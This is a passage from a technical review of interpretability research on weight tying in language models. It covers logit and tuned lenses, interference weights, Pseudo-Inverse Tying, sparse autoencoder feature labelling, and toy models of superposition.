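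Tying is a plausible reason, and *Copy Suppression* mentions it, but the first layer also matters in untied models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) skipped each of the 32 layers of Pythia 6.9B in turn, and only skipping the first did serious damage. They note that earlier work found the same in image networks, which have no token embeddings to tie. A better test would be to delete the raw embedding from an untied model in the same way. If the model's input vectors are already nearly orthogonal to its output vectors, they add little to the logits, so deleting them should not help. Any larger benefit in a matched tied model would be due to the tie.

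### A large weight can be useless

An untied direct path can represent bigrams in the right order, but a large entry in W_E W_U is not necessarily a bigram that the model has learned. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, using a one-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and vectors of 256 numbers. Their appendix does not say whether the model is tied, but the parameter counts show that it is untied. The model has about 2.9 million parameters, or 0.79 million without the embedding and unembedding, and the difference of 2.1 million is the size of two separate 4,096 by 256 matrices. The model also has no normalization layers, so the entries of W_E W_U are exact contributions to the logits.

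In one of their examples, the model has to predict "E" after "IN" in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". The largest direct-path weight from "IN" is instead to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training set.

Turner and colleagues measure a weight's helpfulness as the average change in loss when they remove it. For a weight w from the current token to the logit of token j, the change at one position is

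log(1 − p_j (1 − e^(−w))) + w · [1 if j is the correct next token, otherwise 0]

where p_j is the model's probability for j. Since "utions" is never correct after "IN", the second term is always zero. The first term is negative for any positive w, so removing the weight lowers the loss every time "IN" occurs.

The harm is tiny, though, because other parts of the model keep the probability of "utions" low. A second measure, effectiveness, captures how much a weight changes the output, whether for better or worse. For these weights it is

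½ w² · average of s p_j (1 − p_j)

where s is 1 at positions where the source token occurs and 0 elsewhere. A large weight has almost no effect if p_j stays close to zero. The effectiveness of "utions" is about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues ranked the weights by effectiveness instead of size, "T" came first and "E" second, and all the top entries were plausible upper-case continuations.

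Such weights arise because the direct path has almost 17 million entries, each a product of vectors with only 256 numbers, so training can't set each entry separately. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call the unwanted ones interference weights and attribute them to superposition. Turner and colleagues found them throughout their model. They rewrote it as 331 million weights between tokens, positions, internal features and logits, and could remove the least effective 70% while increasing the loss by only 0.01 nats. Size was a much worse guide to which weights they could remove, though it was sometimes informative. For example, the largest weights from a feature for Chinese text went to Chinese characters and punctuation, and were helpful.

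They did not study a tied model, but the algebra suggests that tying adds a kind of interference. Any useful weight from "Barack" to "Obama" comes with an equal weight from "Obama" to "Barack", which the layers then have to cancel. Olah and colleagues ran into the same restriction in their simplest toy network, which used one matrix to compress its features and its transpose to recover them. This made the weights between features symmetric, so they had to untie the two matrices to imitate an asymmetric circuit.

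Their toy experiments also suggest a way to detect interference. When they trained two copies from different random seeds, the useful weights agreed but the interference weights did not. This check would miss the reversed bigrams in the direct path of a tied language model. If every run learns a large weight from "Barack" to "Obama", every run also has a useless large weight from "Obama" to "Barack".

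### What the logit lens shows at the input

Before the first layer, the state is the token's embedding, so the logit lens gives the direct path again, with the final normalization included. In a tied model, one would expect the top prediction to be the input token itself. In an online discussion of GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, Arora reported that GPT-2's embedding matrix followed by its transpose copies the input token almost perfectly.

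GPT-Neo is also tied, but there the same calculation returned one and the same token for every input. The cause is a large offset shared by all its token vectors. In the 125-million-parameter version the vectors have an average length of 11.4, and the average vector is itself 11 long. If m is that average and each token's vector is e_i = m + r_i, then

e_i · e_j = (m · m + m · r_i) + m · r_j + r_i · r_j

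The bracket is the same for every candidate j, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The term m · r_j does affect the ranking, and it is the same for every input i. When m is long enough, this term outweighs r_i · r_j, and the token furthest along m ranks first for every input. Tying makes the direct path symmetric in both models, but the path copies the input only when the shared offset is small.

Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM and OPT 125M, two older open models, the logit lens often returned the input token as its top prediction in more than half the layers. They do not discuss tying as a cause, though a tied model would produce this result for as long as the token's original vector remained a large part of the hidden state. Tying doesn't always make the input token dominate for so many layers, since the logit lens gives fairly sensible intermediate predictions for GPT-2, which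 has tied weights.

As a result, if the lens returns the input token "Barack" halfway through a tied model, the model may be about to predict "Barack" again, or the state may still contain the token's input embedding. Subtracting that embedding before decoding would help to distinguish the two. The ambiguity is much smaller in an untied model, because the input embedding contributes little to its own token's logit.

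The logit lens has other faults that don't depend on an echo. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B over many texts and compared them with the model's average output. The two differed by 4 to 5 bits in most layers because the lens consistently favoured some tokens over others. For comparison, the average outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits. The tuned lens greatly reduced the bias towards certain tokens.

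### Does a worse tuned-lens score mean a worse model?

The tuned lens can correct for a symmetric direct path, because its learned matrix A sits between the two copies of the embedding and W_E A W_E^T need not be symmetric. Lopardo and colleagues nevertheless found that early layers were harder to decode in tied models. At the input layer, the divergence that remained after training the lens was approximately:

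| Tied and untied model | Tied, bits | Untied, bits |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B, both versions | 9.2 | 7.0 |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B and Pythia-2.8B | 17 | 7 |
| Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B | 25 | 12 |

The gap eventually narrows in all three comparisons, although between GPT-Neo and Pythia it first widens from 10 to 15 bits. In the GPT-Neo and Qwen3 comparisons, the curves start to converge around layer 10. Lopardo and colleagues interpret the gap as a penalty that arises because the first layers of a tied model have unsuitable inputs and contribute less to the final prediction. They can't be certain that this meaningfully harms the model, since later layers may make up for it.

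Two of the tied values, 17 bits for GPT-Neo and 25 for Qwen3, are worse than a lens could achieve by ignoring its input. A lens that gave every token equal probability would have a divergence of at most log₂ V, reached when the model is completely certain of its prediction. That limit is 15.6 bits for GPT-Neo's 50,257 tokens and 17.2 for Qwen3's roughly 152,000. A fixed guess based on how common each token is would normally do better still, and a lens can approximate one through its offset b. These lenses had evidently not finished training, or had trained badly.

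How the lenses were initialized may explain why this affected the tied models more. Belrose and colleagues start every tuned lens as the identity map, so at the input layer it begins as the plain logit lens. If Lopardo and colleagues did the same, their tied lenses could begin with a confident and nearly always wrong prediction, such as the input token, while their untied lenses would begin with something closer to a vague guess. They trained all lenses for the same number of steps, so the tied ones would have needed more correction in the same amount of training.

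The OLMo values are below the limit, so they are more believable, but even a real gap of 2.2 bits would not show that tying makes the model worse. Each token still has its own vector at the input, so no information about the token is missing. The lens measures how well a single affine map can turn that vector into the model's final prediction, while the model has many nonlinear layers to do this. The target also differs between the two models, because each lens has to match its own model's output. If one model makes more confident predictions, its output is harder for the lens to match at the input, where no context is available.

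The GPT-2 experiments also make it doubtful that a tied first layer contributes less. In GPT-2, the first MLP contributes so much that the model can do without the raw embedding afterwards. A high divergence near the input is equally consistent with a first layer that has more to compute.

To show that tying hurts performance, an experiment would need a matched pair of models, lenses trained until they stop improving, and a difference in final loss that accompanies the difference between the lenses. Lopardo and colleagues could have come close to this with their runs that enlarged the input gradient, but they report no lens results for those runs. It would also help to check that the lens is equally faithful in both models. Belrose and colleagues erased individual directions from the states of Pythia 410M and found that those that mattered most to the tuned lens also mattered most to the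 model, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Pythia is untied, so that result doesn't settle how faithful the lens is in a tied model.

### Pseudo-Inverse Tying

Gu, Aleti and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Weight Tying*, argue that ordinary tying shares the parameters without making the two ends of the model properly consistent. They want the unembedding to undo the embedding, in the sense that

W_U W_E = I

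where I is the d by d identity matrix. This product runs in the opposite order from the direct path W_E W_U, which is V by V. The condition means that if one converts a state h into logits and then adds up all the token vectors, each multiplied by its logit, the result is h again.

Ordinary tying doesn't achieve this. It gives W_U W_E = W_E^T W_E, which equals the identity only if the columns of W_E have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. In the three-token example the columns are (2, 1.5, 0) and (0, 1, 1), and the product is

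[6.25 1.5; 1.5 2]

with a semicolon between the rows. Converting a state to logits and back would stretch it, mostly along the first dimension.

Pseudo-Inverse Tying (PIT) builds both matrices from two ingredients. The first is a V by d matrix Z whose columns have length 1 and are perpendicular, so that Z^T Z = I. The second is a d by d matrix T that always has an inverse. The model then uses

E = Z T⁻¹ as its input embedding

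W_out = T Z^T as its unembedding

and the condition holds whatever T is:

W_out E = T Z^T Z T⁻¹ = T T⁻¹ = I

To keep T invertible during training, Gu and colleagues write it as L L^T, where L is a lower-triangular matrix with positive diagonal entries, and train L. If they start from an existing model, they split its embedding matrix into a part with perpendicular columns and a part that only stretches, and use the first part as Z. For a new model, they make Z from random numbers. By default they then freeze Z, so T is the only trainable part of the embeddings.

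They compared PIT with ordinary tying on both pretrained and new models. The table gives the final perplexity on the training text.

| Model | Starting point | Ordinary tying | PIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite4 350M base | trained model | 32.5 | 15.8 |
| Granite4 350M instruct | trained model | 34.0 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3 0.6B base | trained model | 34.0 | 28.1 |
| Qwen3 0.6B instruct | trained model | 34.4 | 25.5 |
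| Cerebras-GPT 256M | trained model | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| Cerebras-GPT 590M | trained model | 33.9 | 41.0 |
| Cerebras-GPT 1.3B | trained model | 20.6 | 16.8 |
| Llama-like 0.3B | random | 17.7 | 50.2 |
| Llama-like 0.6B | random | 36.6 | 56.1 |
| Llama-like 1.2B | random | 18.3 | 65.0 |

PIT did better in six of the seven continued runs and much worse in all three runs from scratch. Gu and colleagues conclude that the constraint stabilizes a model that already has well-organized token vectors but is too strict for one that still has to learn them.

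Freezing Z could account for both results. A new model with PIT starts with random token vectors that it can never adjust individually, which is a severe handicap with or without the inverse. In a trained model, freezing protects vectors that are already good. The ordinary tied models lacked this protection, and their loss rose at the start of continued training before it recovered. The comparison does not include an ordinary tied model with frozen token vectors, which would separate the effect of freezing from that of the inverse. The baselines are also erratic. The 0.6B Llama-like model ended with twice the perplexity of the 0.3B one, so differences between runs may be large compared with some of the gains.

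Gu and colleagues also used LoRA, which trains a small correction to the weights, to test how well the models adapted to new tasks. On coding and mathematics tests, PIT scored higher in 11 of 12 comparisons for the continued models, by at most 1.3 percentage points. It scored lower in all 12 for the new models, by at most 0.7 points. Oddly, the new models differ this little even though their perplexities differ by a factor of up to about 3.6.

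Another of their measurements is hard to explain. They extract the perpendicular part of each matrix and compare the two to show that ordinary tying lets the input and output drift apart. For exact transposes these parts are identical, so the error should be zero. But they report nonzero errors for every ordinary tied model, with a cosine distance of 0.12 for the smallest one trained from scratch. Either those models were not exactly tied or the measurement includes something else. Until that is clear, the errors are weak evidence for drift.

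Their main claim about interpretability is that PIT gives the logit lens a more stable set of token directions to decode with. They support this with algebra but did not apply a lens to any of their models, so it is unknown whether PIT improves lens readings.

The algebra also gives a reason for doubt. Leaving aside the final normalization, the direct path under PIT is

E W_out = Z T⁻¹ T Z^T = Z Z^T

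T cancels, and the matrix is symmetric again. With Z computed from the three-token example, the row for "Barack" becomes 0.78, 0.29 and −0.29, so the token's highest score is still for itself. Z Z^T is as close to the V by V identity matrix as a rank-d matrix can be, measured by the sum of squared differences between entries. Elhage and colleagues had warned against expecting the unembedding to invert the embedding, because a useful direct path contains bigrams. PIT brings the direct path as close as possible to copying the input, so the layers have to supply all the bigrams. A logit lens at the input of a PIT model should therefore identify the current token well but give a poor indication of what the model will predict next.

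## Sparse features in tied and untied language models

In a tied model, a logit lens near the input tends to return the current token, and a similar effect can mislead researchers when they label the latents of a sparse autoencoder. They often multiply a latent's decoder direction by the unembedding and list the highest-scoring tokens, assuming the latent makes these tokens more likely. In a tied model, these may instead be the tokens that activate the latent.

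### Two projections of a latent

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, studied public SAEs for two tied models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and one untied model, Llama-3.1-8B. The SAEs belong to two suites, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. For each latent they calculated two lists of token scores from the weights alone, without running the model on any text. The input projection is

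l_E = w_enc W_E^T

where w_enc is the latent's encoder direction. A token scores highly if its input vector points along that direction, so the token should switch the latent on. The output projection is

l_U = Norm(w_dec) W_U

where w_dec is the decoder direction and Norm is the model's final normalization. A token scores highly here if the latent raises its logit when active.

Liu and Deng call a latent semantic if the top tokens in a list belong together. They considered 23 measures of this and kept three that overlap only moderately:

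- Levenshtein similarity compares the spelling of the top ten tokens. For each pair, it is 1 minus the number of single-character edits that turn one token into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. "http" and "https" score 0.8.
- Cosine similarity compares the embeddings of the same ten tokens.
- Top-100 entropy applies a softmax to the hundred highest scores. It is low when a few tokens dominate.

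A latent must pass all three tests to count as semantic. The measures have no natural cutoffs, so Liu and Deng used the median value in one layer as the threshold for every layer. They chose a layer about two thirds of the way through the model for the output projection (layer 27 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B) and an early layer for the input projection (layer 6 in the same model).

The overall share of semantic latents therefore depends heavily on the choice of threshold. In Gemma-2-9B, the average output-side share is 26% with the threshold at the median, 51% at the 25th percentile and 10% at the 75th. The ordering of layers by share is less sensitive to the threshold. Across this range, its rank correlation with the ordering at the median was at least 0.95 for the output side and 0.72 for the input side.

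The entropy test is questionable on the input side. A hundred equal scores have an entropy of log 100, or 4.6052, and the thresholds are 4.6048 and 4.6050 for the Gemma models and 4.5976 for Llama. When scores are this close together, the entropy is approximately

log 100 − ½ × (variance of the scores)

Liu and Deng normalize the decoder directions but not the encoder directions. A longer encoder direction spreads out the scores and lowers the entropy without changing the ranking of the tokens. Some of the input-side variation over depth could therefore reflect the length of the encoder directions rather than the coherence of the tokens.

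### A U in Gemma and two opposite slopes in Llama

| Model | Projection | Average share of semantic latents | Pattern from first layer to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B (tied) | Output | 24.0% | high, low, high |
| Gemma-2-2B (tied) | Input | 24.7% | high, low, high |
| Gemma-2-9B (tied) | Output | 25.6% | high, low, high |
| Gemma-2-9B (tied) | Input | 25.2% | high, low, high |
| Llama-3.1-8B (untied) | Output | 20.8% | near zero, rising to over 50% |
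| Llama-3.1-8B (untied) | Input | 8.9% | very high, then negligible after the first third |

In both Gemma models, the two projections follow similar U-shaped curves across the layers. In Llama, they move in opposite directions, and both shares are below 1% around layer 11. Liu and Deng conclude that early latents in Llama specialize in recognizing input tokens and late ones in predicting output tokens.

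The language model Llama-3-70B-Instruct was used to check the token lists. It was given five tokens per latent and judged whether they shared one meaning. For each combination of model and projection, it judged latents from eight layers, including 1,000 per layer that passed all three tests and 1,000 that failed all three. Cohen's kappa between its judgments and the test results averaged 0.83, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Leaving out latents that passed only one or two tests made agreement easier, but the result is still good evidence that the tests identify coherent lists. It doesn't show what the latents do, because the judge was given only tokens from the lists.

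### Recognition can look like promotion

The two Llama curves also form a U when overlaid, with recognition on the left and prediction on the right. This suggests a simple explanation for Gemma, which uses one matrix for both. In early layers, the residual stream still contains much of the input token's vector. An SAE has to reconstruct that stream, so some of its decoder directions will resemble token vectors. With tied embeddings, a decoder direction that resembles the vector for "Barack" also gives "Barack" a high output score.

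In the three-token example from the previous section, the tied vectors were (2, 0) for "Barack" and (1.5, 1) for "Obama". Suppose a latent detects "Barack" and has the decoder direction (1, 0). Ignoring normalization, its output scores are 2 for "Barack" and 1.5 for "Obama". With the untied output vectors from the same example, (−1, 0) and (2, −3), the scores are −1 and 2. The latent's top token is therefore "Barack", the token it detects, in the tied model and "Obama", a plausible next token, in the untied model.

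Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, provide the best evidence that this happens in Gemma. For each of 100 latents per layer in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, they listed the top 20 tokens from the latent's output projection and calculated two scores. The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that also appear in its list. For the output score, they amplified the latent while the model processed the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how much the probability of the list's highest-ranked token rose, weighted by its rank.

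In early layers, input scores were high and output scores close to zero, while in the last third of each model this was reversed. For example, the list for a latent in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B consisted of spellings of "primary", and its input score was 0.82 but its output score was 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over, as though the previous word had been "primary".

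Some latents had high scores of both kinds, but their top tokens could still be misleading. The list for a latent in layer 3 began with forms of "have", but amplifying the latent produced "been", which was further down the list. A tied output projection can thus mix the tokens a latent responds to with the tokens it promotes. Amplifying a latent to change the model's text is called steering, and Arad and colleagues found that it was two to three times as effective when they discarded latents with low output scores.

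### What the ablations measure

Liu and Deng also tested whether semantic latents affect the model's output. They set a latent's activation z to zero, which subtracts z · w_dec from the residual stream, and measured the change in the logit of its top output token. They used the text that activates the latent most, cut off at the token where the activation peaks. For comparison, they removed another latent that was active at the same position, had a decoder direction of almost the same length, and failed all three semantic tests.

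| Model and layer | Median absolute logit change, semantic latent | Median absolute logit change, comparison latent | Pairs where the semantic latent had the larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 5 | 1.36 | 0.04 | 92% |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 10 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 96% |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 97% |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 40 | 7.13 | 0.03 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | 1.21 | 0.11 | 92% |
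| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 30 | 4.64 | 0.09 | 88% |

Across all 16 layers tested, the semantic latent had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs. The tests covered every fifth layer of Gemma-2-9B from 5 to 40 and every second layer of Llama from 16 to 30. They include part of the early arm of Gemma's U-shaped curve, but not the model's first five layers. They include no early layers of Llama, where almost no latents pass on the output side, so Gemma's early layers have no untied comparison at the same depth.

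These results don't show whether the early latents in Gemma recognize the current token or predict the next one. The table gives absolute changes, so a rise in the logit counts the same as a fall. Even a consistent fall would be ambiguous. If the "Barack" latent in the tied example has an activation of 2, removing it lowers the logit of "Barack" by 4 unless later layers compensate. This would happen even if "Barack" had no chance of being the next token and the latent served only to pass the current token's identity to later layers.

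The comparison also favours the semantic latents. Liu and Deng measured the effect on the semantic latent's own top token, whichever latent they ablated. Ablation removes the product of a latent's activation and its decoder direction, but they matched only the lengths of the decoder directions. The semantic latent was at its peak activation, while the other latent only had to be active. They also report the change in the whole output distribution, which doesn't depend on one chosen token. At layer 5 of Gemma, the median KL divergence was 0.036 for semantic latents and 0.0001 for the others. This shows that the semantic latents matter more at those positions, but the unequal activations could account for some of the gap, and losing information about the current token would also change the distribution.

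Signed changes are more informative. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) selected latents whose decoder direction closely matches the input vector of a single token. Removing such a latent in the first quarter of Gemma-2-2B's layers lowered that token's logit by an average of 0.020, compared with 0.262 in the last quarter. With a different set of SAEs for the same model, the figures were 0.006 and 0.182. Across their Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-3-1B experiments, early ablations disrupted the states of later layers 4 to 16 times as much as late ones. This fits the view that early latents mostly pass the token's identity to later layers.

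Tying is probably not the only reason recognition and promotion overlap, though. In the untied Llama-3.1-8B, Cho and colleagues found 2,872 latents whose decoder directions match a token's input vector, and removing a latent lowered its token's logit in 88% of cases. The layers must have created this link, since the unembedding is a separate matrix.

Cho and colleagues' results also show how easily tying can make one result look like two. They report that the decoder directions of single-token latents align with the token's embedding (average cosine similarity 0.67) and that the logit lens returns the same token for 89% of them. They describe this as alignment with both the embedding and unembedding spaces. But the detection method behind these figures found almost no such latents in the Llama-based models, so the figures come almost entirely from GPT-2 and Gemma. Those models use the same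 token vectors for both spaces, so the second result adds little to the first.

### Describing latents by their output tokens

The same ambiguity affects methods that describe latents automatically. The usual approach shows a language model the texts that activate a latent most and asks for a short description. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, instead supplied the tokens from the output projection, or the tokens whose logits changed most when they amplified the latent. Activating texts usually gave better descriptions of what switches a latent on, while the output-based methods usually gave better descriptions of its effect. Combining the two approaches worked best. The output projection described effects less well in early layers, as one would expect if the tokens it lists there are the ones the latent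 recognizes.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tried multiplying the decoder direction by the input embedding, but dropped this version because it scored lower in every model, including the tied ones. The score was the share of descriptions that correctly predicted which texts activate the latent more.

| Model | Decoder and unembedding | Decoder and input embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B (tied) | 0.41 | 0.37 |
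| GPT-2 Small (tied) | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (untied) | 0.14 | 0.12 |

The 95% confidence intervals overlap in all three rows. In the two tied models, the original input and output embedding matrices are identical, so any real difference would have to come from other steps, such as normalization. These results are weak evidence against using the input embedding.

The evidence against the encoder direction is no stronger. In a smaller test with 64 Llama latents, multiplying the encoder direction by the input embedding scored 0.16, compared with 0.27 for the decoder direction and the unembedding, and the intervals again overlapped. Both tests averaged over all layers. Liu and Deng's results suggest that the input projection is useful only in the first third of Llama, so an average would hide most of its value. A better method for an untied model might use the input projection for early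 latents and the output projection for late ones.

*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses both projections and adds a check that helps distinguish recognition from promotion. Its method, WeightLens, works on transcoders, which are sparse networks that imitate a model's feedforward block. WeightLens takes candidate input tokens from the input projection and from earlier latents that feed into the one under study. It then runs each token through the model and keeps only those that activate the latent. The output tokens get no such check, and Golimblevskaia and colleagues warn that they can be noisy. An equivalent check would amplify the latent and keep only the output tokens that become more likely, much like the output score of Arad and colleagues.

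### Gemma and Llama differ in more than tying

Liu and Deng attribute the contrast between the two model families to tying, but the families also differ in architecture, training data and tokenizer. Another part of their study shows that such differences can affect latents. They multiplied decoder directions by the matrices that the next layer's attention heads use to form queries and keys, which together determine how much each position attends to the others. They counted "query specialists", latents whose attention would go almost entirely to ten or fewer other latents in at least one head. These made up 54% of latents in Gemma-2-9B and 10% in Llama. In both Gemma models, the number of specialists rose and fell every two layers, matching Gemma 2's alternation between local and full attention. Llama, which has no such alternation, did not show this pattern.

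Liu and Deng also found that semantic latents in Gemma tend to have lower attention scores than other latents. This was also true in Llama's later layers, but in its early layers semantic latents could have higher scores. If early latents play the same role in both models, one might expect high scores in Gemma's early layers too. It's hard to tell how much this counts against the recognition account, because average scores are negative in almost every layer of Llama but change sign with depth in Gemma.

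WeightLens helps to partly separate the effect of tying from that of model family because it includes Llama-3.2-1B, a tied Llama. The share of latents with confirmed input tokens fell in that model's middle layers and partly recovered later, as it did in Gemma-2-2B. In the untied Llama-3.1-8B, the input projection found almost nothing after the first third of the layers. This favours tying over family as the explanation, but the models differ in size, and WeightLens analyses transcoders rather than SAEs and also uses connections from earlier latents. GPT-2, which is also tied, showed no drop in its middle layers. Golimblevskaia and colleagues suggest that the drop comes from the way Llama and Gemma encode token positions.

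The SAEs themselves may also help explain why the input and output projections match in Gemma but diverge in Llama. In Gemma-2-9B, a latent's encoder and decoder directions have an average cosine similarity of about 0.8, falling to about 0.55 in early layers. It is much lower throughout Llama. If the two directions were identical, tying would make the input and output projections equal apart from normalization. The matching U shapes in Gemma are therefore largely the same finding measured twice, and the projections might diverge in Llama even if it were tied.

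But low similarity doesn't explain why the output side of Llama starts near zero. An early SAE in a tied Llama would still have to reconstruct the input vectors, so its decoder directions would match the unembedding. This part of Liu and Deng's result is the hardest to explain without tying.

Cho and colleagues argue that the choice of SAE suite matters more than has been assumed. They removed a single-token latent, then checked the token's rank with a logit lens at the same layer. The rank stayed within twice its original value for 96% to 98% of latents in the Llama Scope SAEs, compared with 62% to 71% for Gemma Scope on the two Gemma 2 models. They interpret the stable ranks as redundancy, with other latents making up for the missing one.

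But they used Llama Scope only on Llama-3.1-8B and a DeepSeek-R1 model derived from it, the only untied models in the study. Their procedure could produce the gap by itself, because it selects latents that match a token's input embedding but measures the damage with the unembedding. In a tied model, the two matrices contain the same vectors, so removing the latent directly lowers the token's score. In untied models, *Representational Capacity* found that a token's two vectors are largely perpendicular, so the token's rank may barely move even if no other latent compensates.

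The comparisons within one model are more convincing. On the tied Gemma-3-1B, the share of latents whose token kept its rank was 91% with Gemma Scope and 68% with a community-made set of SAEs. On Gemma-2-2B, the share of single-token latents fell from 0.95% to 0.60% between layers 1 and 9 in Gemma Scope but rose from 0.20% to 0.97% in the community set. These changes are large, since the selection rule allows at most about 1% per layer. Each comparison uses a single model, so tying can't explain the differences between the SAE sets.

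No published study appears to have compared SAEs on a matched tied and untied pair. The tied and untied OLMo-1B models from Lopardo and colleagues would be a reasonable place to start. Researchers could train several SAEs on each model with the same settings, then multiply the encoder and decoder directions by the input embedding and unembedding matrices. If tying causes the early arm of the U, early decoder directions should match the input embedding in both models but match the unembedding only in the tied one. Amplifying the same latents would show whether the model becomes more likely to produce the tokens on their lists.

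## Symmetric autoencoders as models of superposition

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so when an SAE finds two overlapping directions, researchers can't check whether the model's features overlap too. Much of what they believe about how features are arranged comes instead from a tiny network whose features they choose. The standard version of this network has tied weights.

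### The tied toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a network to squeeze n feature values through a layer of only m numbers and then recover them. Each value x_i is zero with probability S and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1, so a high S makes the features sparse. With x written as a column, the network computes

h = W x

x' = ReLU(W^T h + b) = ReLU(W^T W x + b)

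Training minimizes Σ_i I_i (x_i − x'_i)², where the importance I_i weights the error on feature i. In one experiment with 20 features and 5 dimensions, each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before.

Column w_i of W is the direction in which the encoder writes feature i to the hidden layer, and the decoder has a direction for reading each feature back. (In an SAE, the encoder reads and the decoder writes.) Tying the weights makes a feature's two directions identical. Elhage and colleagues tied them to avoid ambiguity about which direction represents a feature, and this worked well in practice. Their results can't show that reading and writing directions agree, because tying guarantees it.

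Apart from the bias b, the output depends on the weights only through the n by n matrix W^T W. The entry in row i and column j, the dot product w_i · w_j, measures how strongly feature j leaks into output i. Tying makes the matrix symmetric, so feature i leaks into output j just as strongly. Rotating all the directions w_i together leaves every dot product unchanged, so each way of storing the features corresponds to a geometric shape with one corner per feature.

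### Two features on a line, five in a plane

With two features and one dimension, the network can learn W = (1, −1), which gives

W^T W = [1 −1; −1 1]

The input (0.8, 0) becomes (0.8, −0.8), and ReLU sets the incorrect −0.8 to zero. The input (0.8, 0.3) becomes (0.5, −0.5), so the output is (0.5, 0) and both values are wrong. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates the expected squared error for features that are either 0 or 1 and are active with probability p. The error is 2p² when the two features share the dimension, compared with p for a network that stores one feature and always outputs zero for the other, so sharing is better when p is below ½. A linear probe on the same hidden layer explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are, so a mediocre probe score doesn't mean that a feature is missing.

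Tying alone doesn't produce such opposite pairs. In a comment published with Elhage and colleagues' paper, Tom McGrath calculated the exact loss for this case without a bias. When both features are important and often active, the best weights have the same sign and a magnitude of about 0.71, so the network can't distinguish the two features.

Five features in a plane can form a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and the others 144 degrees, with cosines of 0.309 and −0.809. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, the five readings before ReLU are

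1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309

ReLU removes the negative readings but leaves the two positive readings of 0.309. A bias of −0.447 would remove those too, if the squared length of each direction grew to 1.447 to keep the correct reading at 1. But a value of 0.5 would then come out as 0.28, and anything below 0.31 as zero. Trained networks have a slight negative bias, which reduces the unwanted readings while distorting small values less.

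Elhage and colleagues measure the share of a dimension that each feature gets:

D_i = ‖w_i‖² / Σ_j (ŵ_i · w_j)²

where ŵ_i is w_i scaled to length 1. This is ½ for an opposite pair, ⅔ for a triangle and ⅖ for a pentagon. When they trained a network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features clustered at these values and at those of two solid shapes, the tetrahedron (¾) and the square antiprism (⅜). *Spectral Superposition* (2026) offers a proof of why features form separate groups. If they use up all the available dimensions, each group must form a tight frame, an arrangement that covers every direction of its subspace equally.

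These shapes depend on the data even when the weights are tied. Elhage and colleagues got a regular pentagon when each feature was active 5% of the time. When they made one feature rarer, the pentagon became distorted. As that feature became rarer still, the network dropped it and stored the other four as two opposite pairs. Olah and colleagues found pentagon angles in fully trained networks with features active 25% of the time, but no clean shape at 0.1%. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the geometry was partly specific to their toy model.

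### A linear autoencoder without fixed angles

Now suppose the decoder has its own n by m matrix D, and leave out the bias and ReLU. The output is D W x. For any invertible m by m matrix A,

D W = (D A⁻¹)(A W)

so a network with encoder A W and decoder D A⁻¹ gives exactly the same output. Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, showed that training with squared error has a single best overall map. It projects the data onto the subspace of its first m principal components, the directions in which it varies most. The data determines this subspace but not the directions that the encoder uses within it.

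For example, suppose a network gives two features an axis each, with writing directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the same reading directions. Inserting A = [1 1; 0 1] changes the directions as follows:

| Feature | Writing direction | Reading direction |
|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Second | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

The writing directions are now 45 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.71. The features don't interfere, because (1, −1) · (1, 1) = 0, but a researcher who looked only at the encoder would conclude that they do.

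Tying removes most of this freedom. The encoder and decoder remain transposes of each other only if A^T A = I, which allows rotations and reflections but no stretching. The angles between features are therefore determined.

Weight decay has the same effect without tied weights. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, 2019) adds the penalty λ(‖W‖² + ‖D‖²), where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and proves that D = W^T wherever the gradient is zero. In the example, the original and skewed weights compute the same function, but the original weights have a sum of squares of 4 rather than 6, so their penalty is lower. *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (2020) gives each hidden unit a different amount of weight decay. At the best solutions, this also removes the freedom to rotate, leaving only reflections.

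But linear autoencoders don't use superposition. The best ones keep only as many features as they have dimensions, so these theorems don't show whether pairs and polygons require tied weights.

### Untying the nonlinear model

The toy model applies its ReLU after the decoder, so A can still be inserted in the hidden layer without changing the output, and the angles between writing directions are again undetermined. The output depends on D and W only through their product M = D W, so the question is whether M turns out to be symmetric.

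For two features in one dimension, consider W = (R, −1) with reading weights 1/R and −1, where R is any positive number. The product is

M = [1 −1/R; −R 1]

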